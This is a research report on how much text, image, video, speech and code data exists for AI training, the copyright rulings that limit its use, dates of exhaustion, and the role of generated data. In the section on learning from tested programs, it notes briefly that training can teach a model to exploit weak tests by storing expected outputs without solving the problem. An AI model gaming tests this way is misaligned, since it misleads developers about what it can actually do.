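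Suno has withdrawn its older models and says it trained the new ones, called v6, on licensed music and on users' creations and preferences. Universal and Sony object that those creations came from models trained on unlicensed recordings. If a court agrees, training on the output of such models may not protect developers from copyright claims.

### The EU's opt-out

EU copyright law has an exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under a 2019 directive, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't reserved the right. For online material, the owner can reserve it with a machine-readable notice. Robots.txt is one possible form of notice, but a clumsy one, because it sets rules for particular crawlers and not for how they may use the data. Research organizations have a separate exception, which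 owners can't opt out of.

Two rulings by a Munich court suggest that commercial developers often can't rely on the exception, even when the owner hasn't opted out. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, won both cases. In November 2025 the court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple requests retrieved large parts of them, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The court treated the memorized lyrics as copies and held that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model, as Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains. OpenAI is appealing, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026).

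The second ruling, against Suno on 31 July 2026, covers training itself. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying songs in the US for training, storing them in its model, offering the model to the public, and through the songs it generated. It also rejected a defence under the American fair use rule. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

Accounts differ on why the exception failed. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says that Suno had no lawful access because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* emphasizes that Suno had copied whole songs instead of extracting data from them. The second reason would affect far more developers, since nearly all training starts with complete copies. Suno has said it will appeal.

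### Code: a narrow win for GitHub

Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot, an AI coding assistant, sometimes reproduces their code without the author's name or licence. They relied on a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright information from a work. According to their complaint, Copilot's training data included all available public GitHub repositories.

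The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this claim on 16 September 2026. It held that Copilot writes new code from statistical patterns, so its output never contained a copyright notice to remove. The result might have been different if Copilot had retrieved stored files as a search engine does, according to National Law Review's *DMCA Requirements for CMI Removal Not Always Met in AI Code Writing*.

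National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* stresses that much remains undecided. The court didn't decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright. It also refused to consider whether the companies had illegally removed notices from the training data, because the programmers had given up that argument earlier. Two breach-of-contract claims against the companies are still pending.

The case therefore hasn't reduced the supply of public code, though a cautious developer can choose to use less of it. Common Corpus, for example, includes code only if it has a permissive licence.

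### Whether copyright has reduced the volume

In 2024 Epoch AI judged that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total amount of training data by much, though developers might lose some of the best sources. Its argument was mainly about text. Individual authors would find it hard to prove that a developer had used their work and might not want to sue, while large publishers could sell licences.

The point about individuals now looks weaker, because YouTubers, independent musicians and small companies are suing. One of those companies, the car photography firm Evox, says Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Plaintiffs can also get proof more easily once the developer has to hand over its data, as the Suno and Midjourney cases show.

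Epoch AI was right about licensing, at least for music. But licences may cover less music than a developer could scrape. Suno's statement about v6 doesn't give the number of licensed recordings.

The prediction about volume has held so far. None of the US rulings described here stops a developer from training on public data, and collections have kept growing. NVIDIA gathered 3 billion source videos for Cosmos 3 even after the leak about its earlier downloads.

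Video is the main reason to doubt that this will last. Text is spread over millions of sites, but YouTube has about 10 trillion of the estimated 14 to 30 trillion seconds of public video. If the YouTubers win, an outside developer could lose between a third and 70% of that video, while Google would keep its access. A developer who also needed permission from TikTok and Instagram would have little left except licensed footage and its own recordings.

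Forecasters should therefore make at least two estimates of the usable stock, one of everything a developer could download and one of what it could use without breaking any terms or licences. The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| | Main holders | Access for outsiders | Rulings | Settlements | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | many websites; Instagram (Meta) | public pages, unless the site refuses | Getty lost its main UK claim | – | Getty's appeal and US suit; studios against Midjourney; Evox |
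| Video | YouTube (Google); TikTok (ByteDance); Instagram (Meta) | YouTube forbids crawling | only refusals to dismiss | – | YouTubers against at least eight companies |
| Speech | YouTube; podcast publishers | podcast feeds are public; YouTube forbids crawling | – | – | the YouTube suits may also affect soundtracks |
| Music | labels and publishers own the rights; streaming services and YouTube hold files | licences, or disputed downloads | GEMA beat OpenAI and Suno in Munich; both contest the rulings | Udio with Universal and Warner; Suno with Warner | Sony against Udio; Universal and Sony against Suno |
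| Code | GitHub (Microsoft) | public repositories are open; private ones are closed | claim about removed notices failed | – | two contract claims |

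## Measuring demand and calculating an exhaustion date

To turn an estimate of usable data into an exhaustion date, a forecaster also needs to know how large the biggest training datasets are and how fast they grow. Developers publish these figures often enough to show a trend for text, but there are only scattered reports for images, video and audio. For these, uncertainty about growth rates often affects the date more than uncertainty about how much data exists.

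### Two ways to project demand

The simplest projection assumes that datasets will keep growing at their past rate. For text, Villalobos and colleagues used 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer list of models gives 3.7-fold a year for language datasets, but the largest datasets in the list have grown more slowly, from 370 billion tokens for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025, which is 2.5-fold a year. An exhaustion date depends on the largest dataset, so 2.4 is the better figure.

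The other method starts from the computation C that developers will be able to afford. The rules of 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter then give a dataset size of

D = √(20C/6)

If computation grows fivefold a year, the optimal dataset grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. That is close to the historical trend, but individual developers' datasets can differ greatly from the optimal size.

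| Model | Training computation, FLOP | D by the formula, trillion tokens | Reported dataset, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 11 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | 5.2×10²⁵ | 13 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8×10²⁴ | 4 | 36 |
| Inkling | 1.1×10²⁵ | 6 | 45 |

Inkling is an open model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. According to Willison (2026), it uses 41 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The computation in the table is 6 times the product of these two numbers. The other three rows use Epoch AI's list.

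Qwen3 was trained on nine times as much data as the formula predicts, because its developers overtrained it. Overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the dataset by √k for the same computation, so ninefold more data means about 80-fold overtraining. The model's design may also explain part of the gap. Qwen3 and Inkling use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, while the rule of 20 comes from models that use all of them. Villalobos and colleagues expected less overtraining in the most expensive runs, because it costs more there, and the two Llama models fit that expectation.

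The 2024 forecast gave the two projections equal weight by averaging, for each year, their probabilities that datasets would have reached a given size. The projections nearly coincide until about 2030, when the one based on computation starts to slow because of limits on chips, electricity and money. The choice of projection therefore has little effect on a forecast for 2028 but a large effect on one for the 2040s.

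### Why computation is a poor guide for images, video and sound

The square-root formula assumes that researchers know the best balance between model size and data. Even for text, researchers revised the recommended balance within two years. In their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues called their computation-based forecast for images more uncertain than the one for text, because researchers understood less about how vision models scale and because images can have different resolutions.

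Three early models that learned from captioned pictures show how loosely image data has followed computation. The figures are from Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Training computation, FLOP | Captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, January 2021) | 1.0×10²² | 400 million |
| ALIGN (Google, June 2021) | 2.6×10²² | 1.6 billion |
| PaLI (Google, September 2022) | 1.7×10²³ | 1.6 billion |

By the formula, the number of images should have risen 1.6-fold from CLIP to ALIGN and 2.6-fold from ALIGN to PaLI. It rose fourfold from CLIP to ALIGN and did not rise from ALIGN to PaLI.

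The formula also expresses demand in tokens, which a forecaster has to convert into images. A compute-optimal training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 5.8 trillion tokens, equivalent to 180 billion images at 32 tokens each, 22 billion at 258, or 5.6 billion at 1,024.

Sound has the same problem, sometimes within a single system. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi's speech model, in which a tokenizer produces 200 codes per second and a small network merges them into 6.25 units per second for the main model. A trillion tokens would be 1.4 million hours of sound at the first rate and 44 million hours at the second.

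Finally, projections of C usually follow the largest training runs, which are for language models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released six months after PaLI, took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times as much as PaLI. Using GPT-4's computation to estimate the demand for captioned images would have given a figure about 11 times too high (√120), even if the formula were right.

Past dataset sizes are therefore the better starting point for these kinds of data, despite the gaps in the record. The forecaster has to count distinct items. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) explains that Epoch AI counts each example once, however often the model sees it. But some developers report totals that include repeats, such as the 4.1 trillion tokens for StarCoder2-15B.

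### The formula for the date

Let S be the effective stock and D the largest dataset today. If datasets grow by a factor of g each year and the stock by a factor of s, then after t years they will be D × g^t and S × s^t. Setting these equal gives the number of years left:

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g/s)

The calculation for text in 2024 uses S = 400 trillion tokens, D = 15 trillion (the size of Llama 3's dataset), g = 2.4 and s = 1.05. This gives t = ln(26.7)/ln(2.29) = 3.28/0.83, or 4.0 years. Llama 3 was released in April 2024, so the exhaustion date is spring 2028, the same year as the published median. With the headline stock of 300 trillion, t is 3.6 years and the date is late 2027.

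The formula also reproduces the other scenarios in the 2024 forecast. Fivefold overtraining multiplies D by √5, which brings the exhaustion date forward by ln(2.24)/0.83, or one year, to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining multiplies D by 10 and brings the date forward by 2.8 years, to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues gave the same dates. They also estimated that private posts and messages could raise the stock from about 1,000 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, while the formula gives 1.3 years.

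If the stock grows at least as fast as the datasets, the data never runs out. Small errors in s or g change the date greatly when s is only slightly smaller than g, or when the date is far off. An error of 1% in g moves the date about t times as far as an error of 1% in S, where t is the number of years left, so it moves the date about 3 times as far with 3 years left and 40 times as far with 40 years left.

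The value of s comes from a model of internet use. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the world's population by the share of people online, and assumed that each user adds a constant amount of data a year. The share online rises steeply at first and then levels off. They tested the model on the number of Reddit posts, and it fit better than a simple exponential curve. In the model, growth of the image stock slows from 8% a year in 2022 to 1% by 2100. High-quality text depends more on professionals such as scientists and authors, so they assumed that it grows by 4 to 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

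### The forecasts made in 2022

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues published a median exhaustion date and a 90% interval for each kind of data and each way of projecting demand.

| Stock | From past growth | From computation |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

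The computation-based median for images is 2038.8, which some accounts round to 2039. The team didn't take these dates as predictions of when progress would slow. Its members estimated the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 20%.

The 2046 exhaustion date for images does not follow from the paper's numbers. The largest image dataset had 3 billion pictures, and dataset size doubled every 41.5 months, or grew by 22% a year. The stock was 4.36 trillion pictures, 1,453 times the largest dataset, and grew by 8% a year. The formula then gives ln(1,453)/ln(1.22/1.08), or about 60 years. Images would last until about 2082, twenty years beyond the end of the published interval.

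Changing the size of the stock doesn't remove the discrepancy. Even if people had stopped adding pictures in 2022, datasets growing by 22% a year would have taken 36 years to reach the size of the stock. If the stock had also been only 0.811 trillion pictures, probably the intended lower bound, they would have taken 28 years. A larger starting dataset is also an implausible explanation, because it would have to be about 85 times the size of the largest dataset at the time.

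Faster growth in demand is the more likely reason. To reach the stock by 2046, image datasets would have to grow by about 48% a year, more than twice the published rate. The authors mention that a few recent datasets were far above the old trend, but they didn't know whether these marked a new one. Their simulation may have given some weight to a faster trend that the table of growth rates leaves out, but they don't say so.

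The text forecasts differ from the formula in the same direction, though by less.

| Stock | Date by the formula | Published date from past growth |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2025 | 2024 |
| Low-quality text | 2035 | 2032 |
| Images | 2082 | 2046 |

This pattern also suggests that demand in the simulation grew faster than the published rates. The authors released their code, so other researchers can check this, but until someone does, 2046 is a poor basis for a new forecast.

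### How the forecasts have fared

The forecast for high-quality text predicted demand well but underestimated supply. The 2022 paper estimated the stock at 9 trillion words, or roughly 10 trillion tokens. Databricks' DBRX reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens in March 2024, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion a month later, so the largest datasets passed the estimated stock almost exactly on the forecast date. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens exceeded even the upper bound of 17 trillion words, or about 21 trillion tokens.

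The forecast failed because it counted only a list of preferred sources as good text, when filtered web pages could replace books and papers. A forecast that counts only professionally filmed video or human-transcribed speech as usable could fail for the same reason.

It is too early to judge the low-quality text forecast by its dates, but we can check the growth in demand. The largest dataset in October 2022 was equivalent to about 2.5 trillion tokens. Extending the two published trends to July 2026 gives very different results.

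| | Trillion tokens in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 trend (69% a year from 2.5 trillion) | 18 |
| Largest reliable disclosed dataset, Inkling | 45 |
| 2024 trend (2.4-fold a year from Llama 3) | 107 |

Demand has grown faster than the 2022 paper assumed but, as far as developers disclose it, more slowly than the 2024 revision assumed. The sizes of disclosed datasets followed the revision's trend until Qwen3 in April 2025, but from Llama 3 to Inkling they grew only 1.6-fold a year.

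Dataset growth may not have slowed for the most advanced models. Grok 4's training run used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which would be enough for a compute-optimal dataset of 41 trillion tokens. That is close to the 44 trillion that the 2024 trend implies for July 2025, when Grok 4 was released. But xAI hasn't disclosed the dataset's actual size, and any compute spent on later stages of training would leave less for the main dataset.

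The median exhaustion date of 2028, estimated in 2024, therefore looks somewhat early. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens and Inkling as the starting point, the formula gives late 2028 if datasets return to growing 2.4-fold a year, and early 2031 if they keep growing 1.6-fold. Both dates are within the published 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Inkling's dataset is 15% of that stock, so no public evidence suggests that exhaustion will come at the early end of the interval.

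The stock may also be larger than the 2024 revision assumed. A technical paper on Microsoft's language model MAI-Thinking-1, quoted by Willison, describes a crawl of 1.2 trillion web pages, of which 794 billion remained after Microsoft blocked unwanted sites, such as those with adult content or pirated material. The 2024 forecast was based on about 250 billion indexed pages, so the filtered crawl is about 3.2 times as large. If the usable text were larger by the same factor, exhaustion would come 1.4 years later at 2.4-fold annual growth. The true gain is probably smaller, because many of the extra pages may be near-copies or have little text.

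The evidence conflicts on how fast demand for images is growing. At the published growth rate of 22% a year, the largest training set should have grown from 3 billion images in 2022 to about 5.5 billion by late 2025. The HunyuanVideo team's filtered set of 5 billion is close to that projection. But developers have trained another model on 100 billion images, 33 times the 2022 record. Even if they had taken until the end of 2026 to do so, the record would have grown 2.3-fold a year, as fast as text.

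The developers probably filtered the two sets with different strictness, so each set should be compared with a stock filtered in the same way. Either way, supply is tighter than the 2022 paper assumed, because 100 billion images is almost three-quarters of the 136 billion that Google reportedly indexes.

### The largest documented training sets

| Data | Largest documented set | Model |
|---|---|---|
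| Text | 36 trillion tokens | Qwen3 |
| Text, images, audio and video together | 45 trillion tokens | Inkling |
| Images | 100 billion | an image-and-text model |
| Images after strict filtering | 5 billion | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
| Video after filtering | 0.4–2.2 million hours | HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
| Speech | over 100 million hours | MiMo-Audio |
| Code | at most 7.5 trillion tokens | Qwen3-Coder |

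These are minimums, and Inkling's total can't be broken down by modality. Willison found almost nothing of interest in its training data documentation except that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties. The Qwen3-Coder figure, from Epoch AI's list, covers the model's whole dataset and doesn't separate code from other text.

The speech figure is the most surprising, because Xiaomi used about a hundred times as much audio as the largest open collection, YODAS v3, which has 1.1 million hours. *MiMo-Audio* reports that the model processed 2.4 trillion audio tokens in the second stage of training. At 6.25 tokens per second, that is 384 billion seconds, or 107 million hours, which is consistent with the claim. The number of distinct hours could be lower, because the team prepared the data in several formats, such as transcription and speech continuation, and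 may have used some recordings more than once.

A hundred million hours is 360 billion seconds, which is 36 to 72% of Epoch AI's estimate of all public audio and more than the estimated total for all podcasts. Xiaomi's team lists podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts, interviews and conference recordings as sources, and describes its collection as "hundreds of millions of hours", apparently before filtering. Even 200 million hours would be 720 billion seconds, more than the 300 to 600 billion that podcasts, songs and broadcasts seem to supply. Xiaomi probably took much of its speech from the soundtracks of online videos; otherwise, the existing counts of audio are too low.

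The results also give other developers a reason to collect more data. The team reports that the model could barely perform tasks such as imitating a voice from examples until it had processed about 0.7 trillion tokens, and then improved abruptly. The team also says its dataset is ten times as large as that of any earlier open speech model.

### New dates for each kind of data

The next table applies the formula to each modality. It counts from the end of 2026 and treats the largest suitable dataset as current. The early date combines the smallest stock with the largest dataset and the fastest growth in demand, and the late date uses the opposite extremes. The middle date uses the geometric midpoint of each range.

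| | Effective stock | Largest dataset | Yearly growth of datasets | Yearly growth of stock | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, trillion tokens | 100–1,000 | 45 | 1.6–2.4-fold | 5% | 2027 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Public images, billion | 22–1,700 | 5 | 1.22–2.4-fold | 8% | 2028 | 2034 | 2074 |
| Public video, billion seconds | 1,500–15,000 | 1.6–8 | 1.5–2.4-fold | 15% | 2034 | 2041 | 2061 |
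| Public speech, billion seconds | 290–14,000 | 360 | 1.5–2.4-fold | 10% | passed | 2030 | 2038 |
| Public code, trillion tokens | 10–25 | 4.9 | 1.5–2.4-fold | 25% | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 |

Several of these inputs are assumptions. The image stock starts from 136 billion public pictures at the low end and five times as many at the high end, of which developers keep 10 to 50% after filtering. The speech stock includes only podcasts, songs and broadcasts at the low end and adds speech from online video at the high end, with 61% surviving the filters, as in Granary. For both images and speech, as for video, the assumptions are that 80 to 100% of the data is not machine-made and that repetition multiplies it two- to fivefold.

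No recent growth trend is available for video, speech or code, so the range of 1.5 to 2.4 is a guess. It has some support from NVIDIA, which kept about 100 million video clips after filtering for its first Cosmos models in January 2025 and 348 million for Cosmos 3 in 2026. That is growth of at least 1.9-fold a year.

Code is a special case because one developer can download nearly all of the public stock. BigCode trained StarCoder2 on all the code that passed its filters, so its dataset was as large as its usable stock. A developer who did the same with the newest version of The Stack would have 4.9 trillion tokens, or the equivalent of 10 to 25 trillion with repetition. Stricter filters would shrink the dataset and the stock equally, so they would not change the exhaustion date. Public code is therefore close to exhaustion whichever filter is used, although the stock is also growing unusually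 fast.

The early case for speech can't be right as it stands, because Xiaomi's dataset is larger than the low estimate of the stock even after the allowance for repetition. This is further evidence that forecasts for speech should include online video.

The image dates also depend on comparing each dataset with a stock of images selected by the same standard. The table uses the filtered set of 5 billion. Comparing the set of 100 billion with all public images instead, allowing for repetition and assuming 2.4-fold growth, gives a date between 2028 and 2031. Developers who accept almost any picture may run short well before selective developers, because they are already much closer to using all the images available to them.

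The last table shows which input matters most. It lists how many years the exhaustion date moves when each input changes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their midpoints.

| | Effective stock | Growth of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Images | 9.5 | 25 |
| Video | 4.6 | 17 |
| Speech | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Code | 2.2 | 4.6 |

For images, video and code, the exhaustion date depends most on how fast datasets grow. For text and speech, it depends more on the size of the stock, because estimates of the stock range widely and the middle date is only about three years away.

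The remaining inputs have smaller effects. The fivefold uncertainty about the size of HunyuanVideo's dataset moves the video date by 3.2 years. Changing the stock's growth rate by five percentage points in either direction moves the video date by a total of 2.5 years, the image date by 1.6 years, and the other dates by about half a year.

Losing access to YouTube would make the middle exhaustion date only 0.8 to 2.4 years earlier for an outside developer. But if video datasets grew 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold, exhaustion would come 4.6 years earlier. A yearly record of the largest image and video datasets, including their hours and filters, would therefore improve these forecasts more than another count of what is online.

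## Where generated data and other modalities can fill a gap

A developer who has used all the suitable data can repeat it, generate more, or train on another modality. Repeating images and audio seems to help less than was assumed for the dates in the previous section. For *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 training experiments on text, images and audio. For images, a second pass over the same data helped 63% as much as a pass over fresh data, a third pass 23% as much, and a fifth 3%. By their formula, repetition can multiply the value of a dataset by at most 2 for images and 2.8 for audio.

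The earlier dates assumed a two- to fivefold gain. Using 2 instead of the midpoint of 3.2 would make the middle date for images about a year earlier. The true limit may be higher, because the team used *mixture-of-experts* models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token and may overfit repeated data faster than other models.

Generating data works best when checking an output is easier and more reliable than producing it. Epoch AI gives code as an example. Checking matters less when the generator starts from the answer, as when a program draws a chart from a table of numbers and so already has the correct labels.

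### Learning from programs that pass their tests

Developers can turn a set of programming problems into much more training data in five steps:

1. They collect problems with tests, which specify what a correct program should output for certain inputs.
2. A model writes many solutions to each problem.
3. A computer runs each solution in isolation and records whether it passes every test.
4. The developers discard failures and near-copies, then train the model on the rest.
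5. They give the improved model harder problems and repeat the process.

In a variant called *reinforcement learning*, the failures are useful too, because training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

A model can solve problems it usually gets wrong if it makes many attempts. If 2% of its attempts at a problem are correct, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one correct one. But if the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts don't help.

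This approach can produce far more text than it starts with. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, started with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens, or roughly 100,000 for each human-written one. The estimate covers all of R1's reasoning training, not only code, and doesn't show how much new text would have been needed for the same improvement.

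Weak tests can ruin the results, especially on hard problems. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and also 10% of the wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 9% |

In the last case, the model would train mostly on wrong programs. More attempts would produce more accepted programs, but the same proportion of them would be wrong. Training can also teach the model to exploit the tests, for example by storing the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

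Much programming work has no adequate test. A computer can check whether a program sorts a list, but not whether a colleague will understand the code in a year or whether customers will like the design. Developers can use a language model to judge such work, but its mistakes have the same effect as weak tests.

Tests could help fill the data gap for rare programming languages. A problem defined by inputs and outputs works as well in Julia as in Python, so developers can reuse the same tests. The model still has to know enough Julia to pass them occasionally.

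### What generated data costs

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating a data point would take about as much computation as training on it, if the new model used ten times as much training computation as the model that generates the data. The same reasoning works for any ratio of training computation between the two models.

Suppose the generator has N parameters. With compute-optimal training, the new model has √k times as many, so training it takes 6√k × N operations per token. Writing a token normally takes the generator 2N operations. To match the quality of a model trained with k times as much computation, it has to spend more on each token, for example by reasoning step by step. Epoch AI assumed that spending ten times as much would be enough for k = 10. If that holds for other ratios, each token takes 2kN operations, and

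cost of generating / cost of training = 2kN / (6√k × N) = √k/3

For k = 10, this ratio is √10/3, or about 1.05, so generating all the training data would roughly double the total computation needed. If the computation available for training grows fivefold a year, a developer would have twice as much about five months later. For k = 100, generation would take 3.3 times as much computation as training.

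The result also depends on how the developer uses the data:

- If only a quarter of the outputs pass the checks, generation costs four times as much.
- If the developer overtrains the new model tenfold, it has fewer parameters and is cheaper to train per token, so the ratio rises from 1.05 to 3.3.
- If the new model trains on each token four times, the cost of generation relative to training falls to a quarter.

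The weakest assumption is that extra computation can keep improving the output. Epoch AI said the gains usually level off after 10 to 100 times the normal amount of computation, although they may continue for code with unlimited attempts. It called the calculation very speculative because nobody had yet shown this method working for the main training of a leading model. A year later, *AI in 2030* reported a widespread belief that leading models relied heavily on synthetic data.

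Paying people to write instead would be far more expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying people makes more sense for small, specialized collections, such as conversations recorded with each speaker on a separate channel.

### Generated pictures and rewritten captions

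Generated images are hard to check. A program can detect blur or an obvious mismatch with the caption, but it can't reliably determine whether a tumour in a medical scan is realistic. Fan and others trained image models on generated pictures in a 2023 study, which Villalobos and colleagues cite as evidence that synthetic data can scale worse than real data.

Vision models can learn from even crude synthetic pictures. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) cites an experiment in which a language model wrote programs that drew pictures, and vision models trained on those pictures could then process real photographs.

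Caption rewriting is easier to check, because the image is real and a second model can compare it with the new caption. It also addresses the shortage of paired data. If a model captioned all 136 billion images that Google reportedly indexes, the resulting set of pairs would be about ten times as large as CommonPool.

Captioning all the pictures would take about 7×10²³ operations, only roughly a seven-hundredth of Grok 4's training run. This assumes a model with 7 billion parameters that reads 258 tokens per picture and writes 100, which would take about 5×10¹² operations per picture.

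When Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced web captions with machine-written ones in *Beyond Language Modeling*, their model answered questions about pictures better but predicted ordinary text worse. They suggest this happened because the new captions were less like normal writing. On a measure of distance from their web text, the original captions scored 0.196, captions from a stock photo library 0.215 and the machine-written captions 0.286. Three collections of captions are too few to establish the cause.

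The team got better results by using web pictures to teach the model to describe images and stock photographs to teach it to generate them. A developer may therefore want to keep some original captions and use the rewritten ones only where they help.

### Machine transcripts and synthetic speech

Automatic transcription is similar to caption rewriting because the recording is real and only the text is generated. Developers can transcribe each recording with two systems and keep only the passages where they agree. This catches random errors, but not mistakes that both systems make, such as misspelling an unusual name the same way.

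Synthetic speech is generated from text, so the transcript is known in advance, and a speech recognition system can check whether the voice pronounced the words clearly. Quantity isn't the obstacle, since reading a trillion words aloud at 140 words per minute would produce about 119 million hours of speech, slightly more than the 100 million hours Xiaomi used for MiMo-Audio.

Variety in speech is harder to generate. Checking the words in a synthetic recording doesn't show whether an accent is authentic or a pause sounds natural. A synthesizer can imitate only the kinds of voices it was trained on, so it is least useful for the hundreds of languages with about ten hours of transcribed speech. Developers would need more recordings from those communities to build a good synthesizer.

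Synthetic data can also connect speech with text. Khandelwal and colleagues' audio training data included synthetic sequences that alternate between the two, but they didn't measure how much these sequences contributed.

### Simulators and generated video for robots

Simulators and game engines can supply the labels that ordinary video lacks. The software has the position of every object and the command that moved each of a simulated robot's joints, so it can save both with the footage. It can also check whether the robot picked up a cup, and run thousands of attempts without damaging real equipment.

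Simulated data is only as accurate as the simulation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had a perfect simulation because a simulated game follows exactly the same rules as a real one. Epoch AI says that DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computation to simulate games as to train the program. A simulated kitchen only approximates friction, soft cloth and spilled liquid, so a robot could learn a movement that relies on the simulation's errors and fails in a real kitchen.

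A video generator such as NVIDIA's Cosmos can produce scenes that nobody has modelled in a simulator. But it doesn't provide exact positions or forces, and objects in its videos may change shape or pass through each other. Developers also need real recordings of a robot's movements to check whether the generator predicts their effects correctly. Generated video can therefore supplement a small robot dataset, but it can't replace real recordings entirely.

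### Whether pictures and sound improve a model's text

If training on pictures made a model better at language, a developer short of text could use pictures instead. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added a term to the usual scaling formula to measure whether two kinds of data help each other or compete for the model's capacity. The study ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data and models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters.

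Four studies from 2026 tested newer models that learned from text and pictures together from the start.

| Study | What the models learn to produce | Effect of pictures on text |
|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | text, images and audio | 100 billion image tokens cancel about 50 billion of 1 trillion text tokens |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | text | similar test scores, but 5–17% more total computation for the same error |
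| *More Than Seeing* | text | average difference in error of 0.006% |
| Tong and colleagues | text and images | little change |

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect of each modality on the others separately. In their formula, the effective amount of text is

D′ = D × e^(v × h)

where D is the number of text tokens, h is the share of the mixture that is images, and v is −0.558. In an even mixture of text and images, the text is worth about 24% less than it would be alone. Audio had no clear effect on text, since the measured value of v varied too much between model sizes to show whether it helped or hurt.

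Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller penalty in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained models on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text. To match the error of a text-only model, the mixed models needed 4.7 to 16.9% more total computation but 5 to 10% less computation on the separate text data, so the picture data replaced a little of that text.

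That small saving probably came from the captions and articles around the pictures. A follow-up by the same team, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), kept all the text and replaced every image with identical blank tokens. The error on ordinary text changed by no more than 0.13%, and the average difference was almost zero. This is close to a direct measurement of how much text an image can replace, which was roughly none for general text prediction. The images did help the models predict the text that accompanied them. Removing them raised the error on that text by 3 to 8%, and the effect grew as training computation increased.

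The models trained on pictures also did better on some spatial problems written entirely in words. They improved most consistently at locating objects, navigating and planning a series of moves, and less consistently at geometry and physical common sense. Pictures may therefore supply some information that is scarce in writing, even if they can't replace text in general.

Tong and colleagues trained models on 520 billion text tokens and as many tokens of other data. Adding ordinary video slightly improved predictions on one collection of text, while adding captioned pictures made them slightly worse. On a second collection, less similar to the training text, every mixture gave slightly worse predictions than text alone.

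These results conflict less than they seem to. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formula, making text worth 24% less raises the part of the error due to limited data by only about 10%, and that part is a small share of the total error. Model design may also matter, since Wu and colleagues' models never had to generate images, and Tong and colleagues' models used some separate parameters for text and images. None of the four studies found a large general benefit for text.

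### Where text and ordinary video can replace scarcer data

Training on text improves a model's understanding of images more than training on images improves its handling of text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on 50 billion vision tokens plus 0 to 200 billion text tokens. Every increase in text improved their understanding of images, and text also improved image generation.

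Khandelwal and colleagues agree about understanding but not generation. When they analysed the two tasks separately, they found that text helped with understanding but interfered with generation. By their figures, image data in a mixture that is 80% text is worth about 38% more for understanding and 44% less for generation. They trained their models to predict image tokens one after another, while the other team used diffusion, which may explain the disagreement.

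*Learning to See Before Seeing* reports that models learn visual reasoning mainly from reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, and visual perception from a broad range of writing. Code and mathematics are comparatively easy to generate and check, so synthetic text might partly make up for a shortage of images that require reasoning.

Audio gains less from other modalities. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text interfered with it slightly and images much more. In a mixture that is half images, the audio data is worth about a third less. A developer short of speech data therefore can't make up the shortage with images, and may need a larger model to avoid losing quality when training on both.

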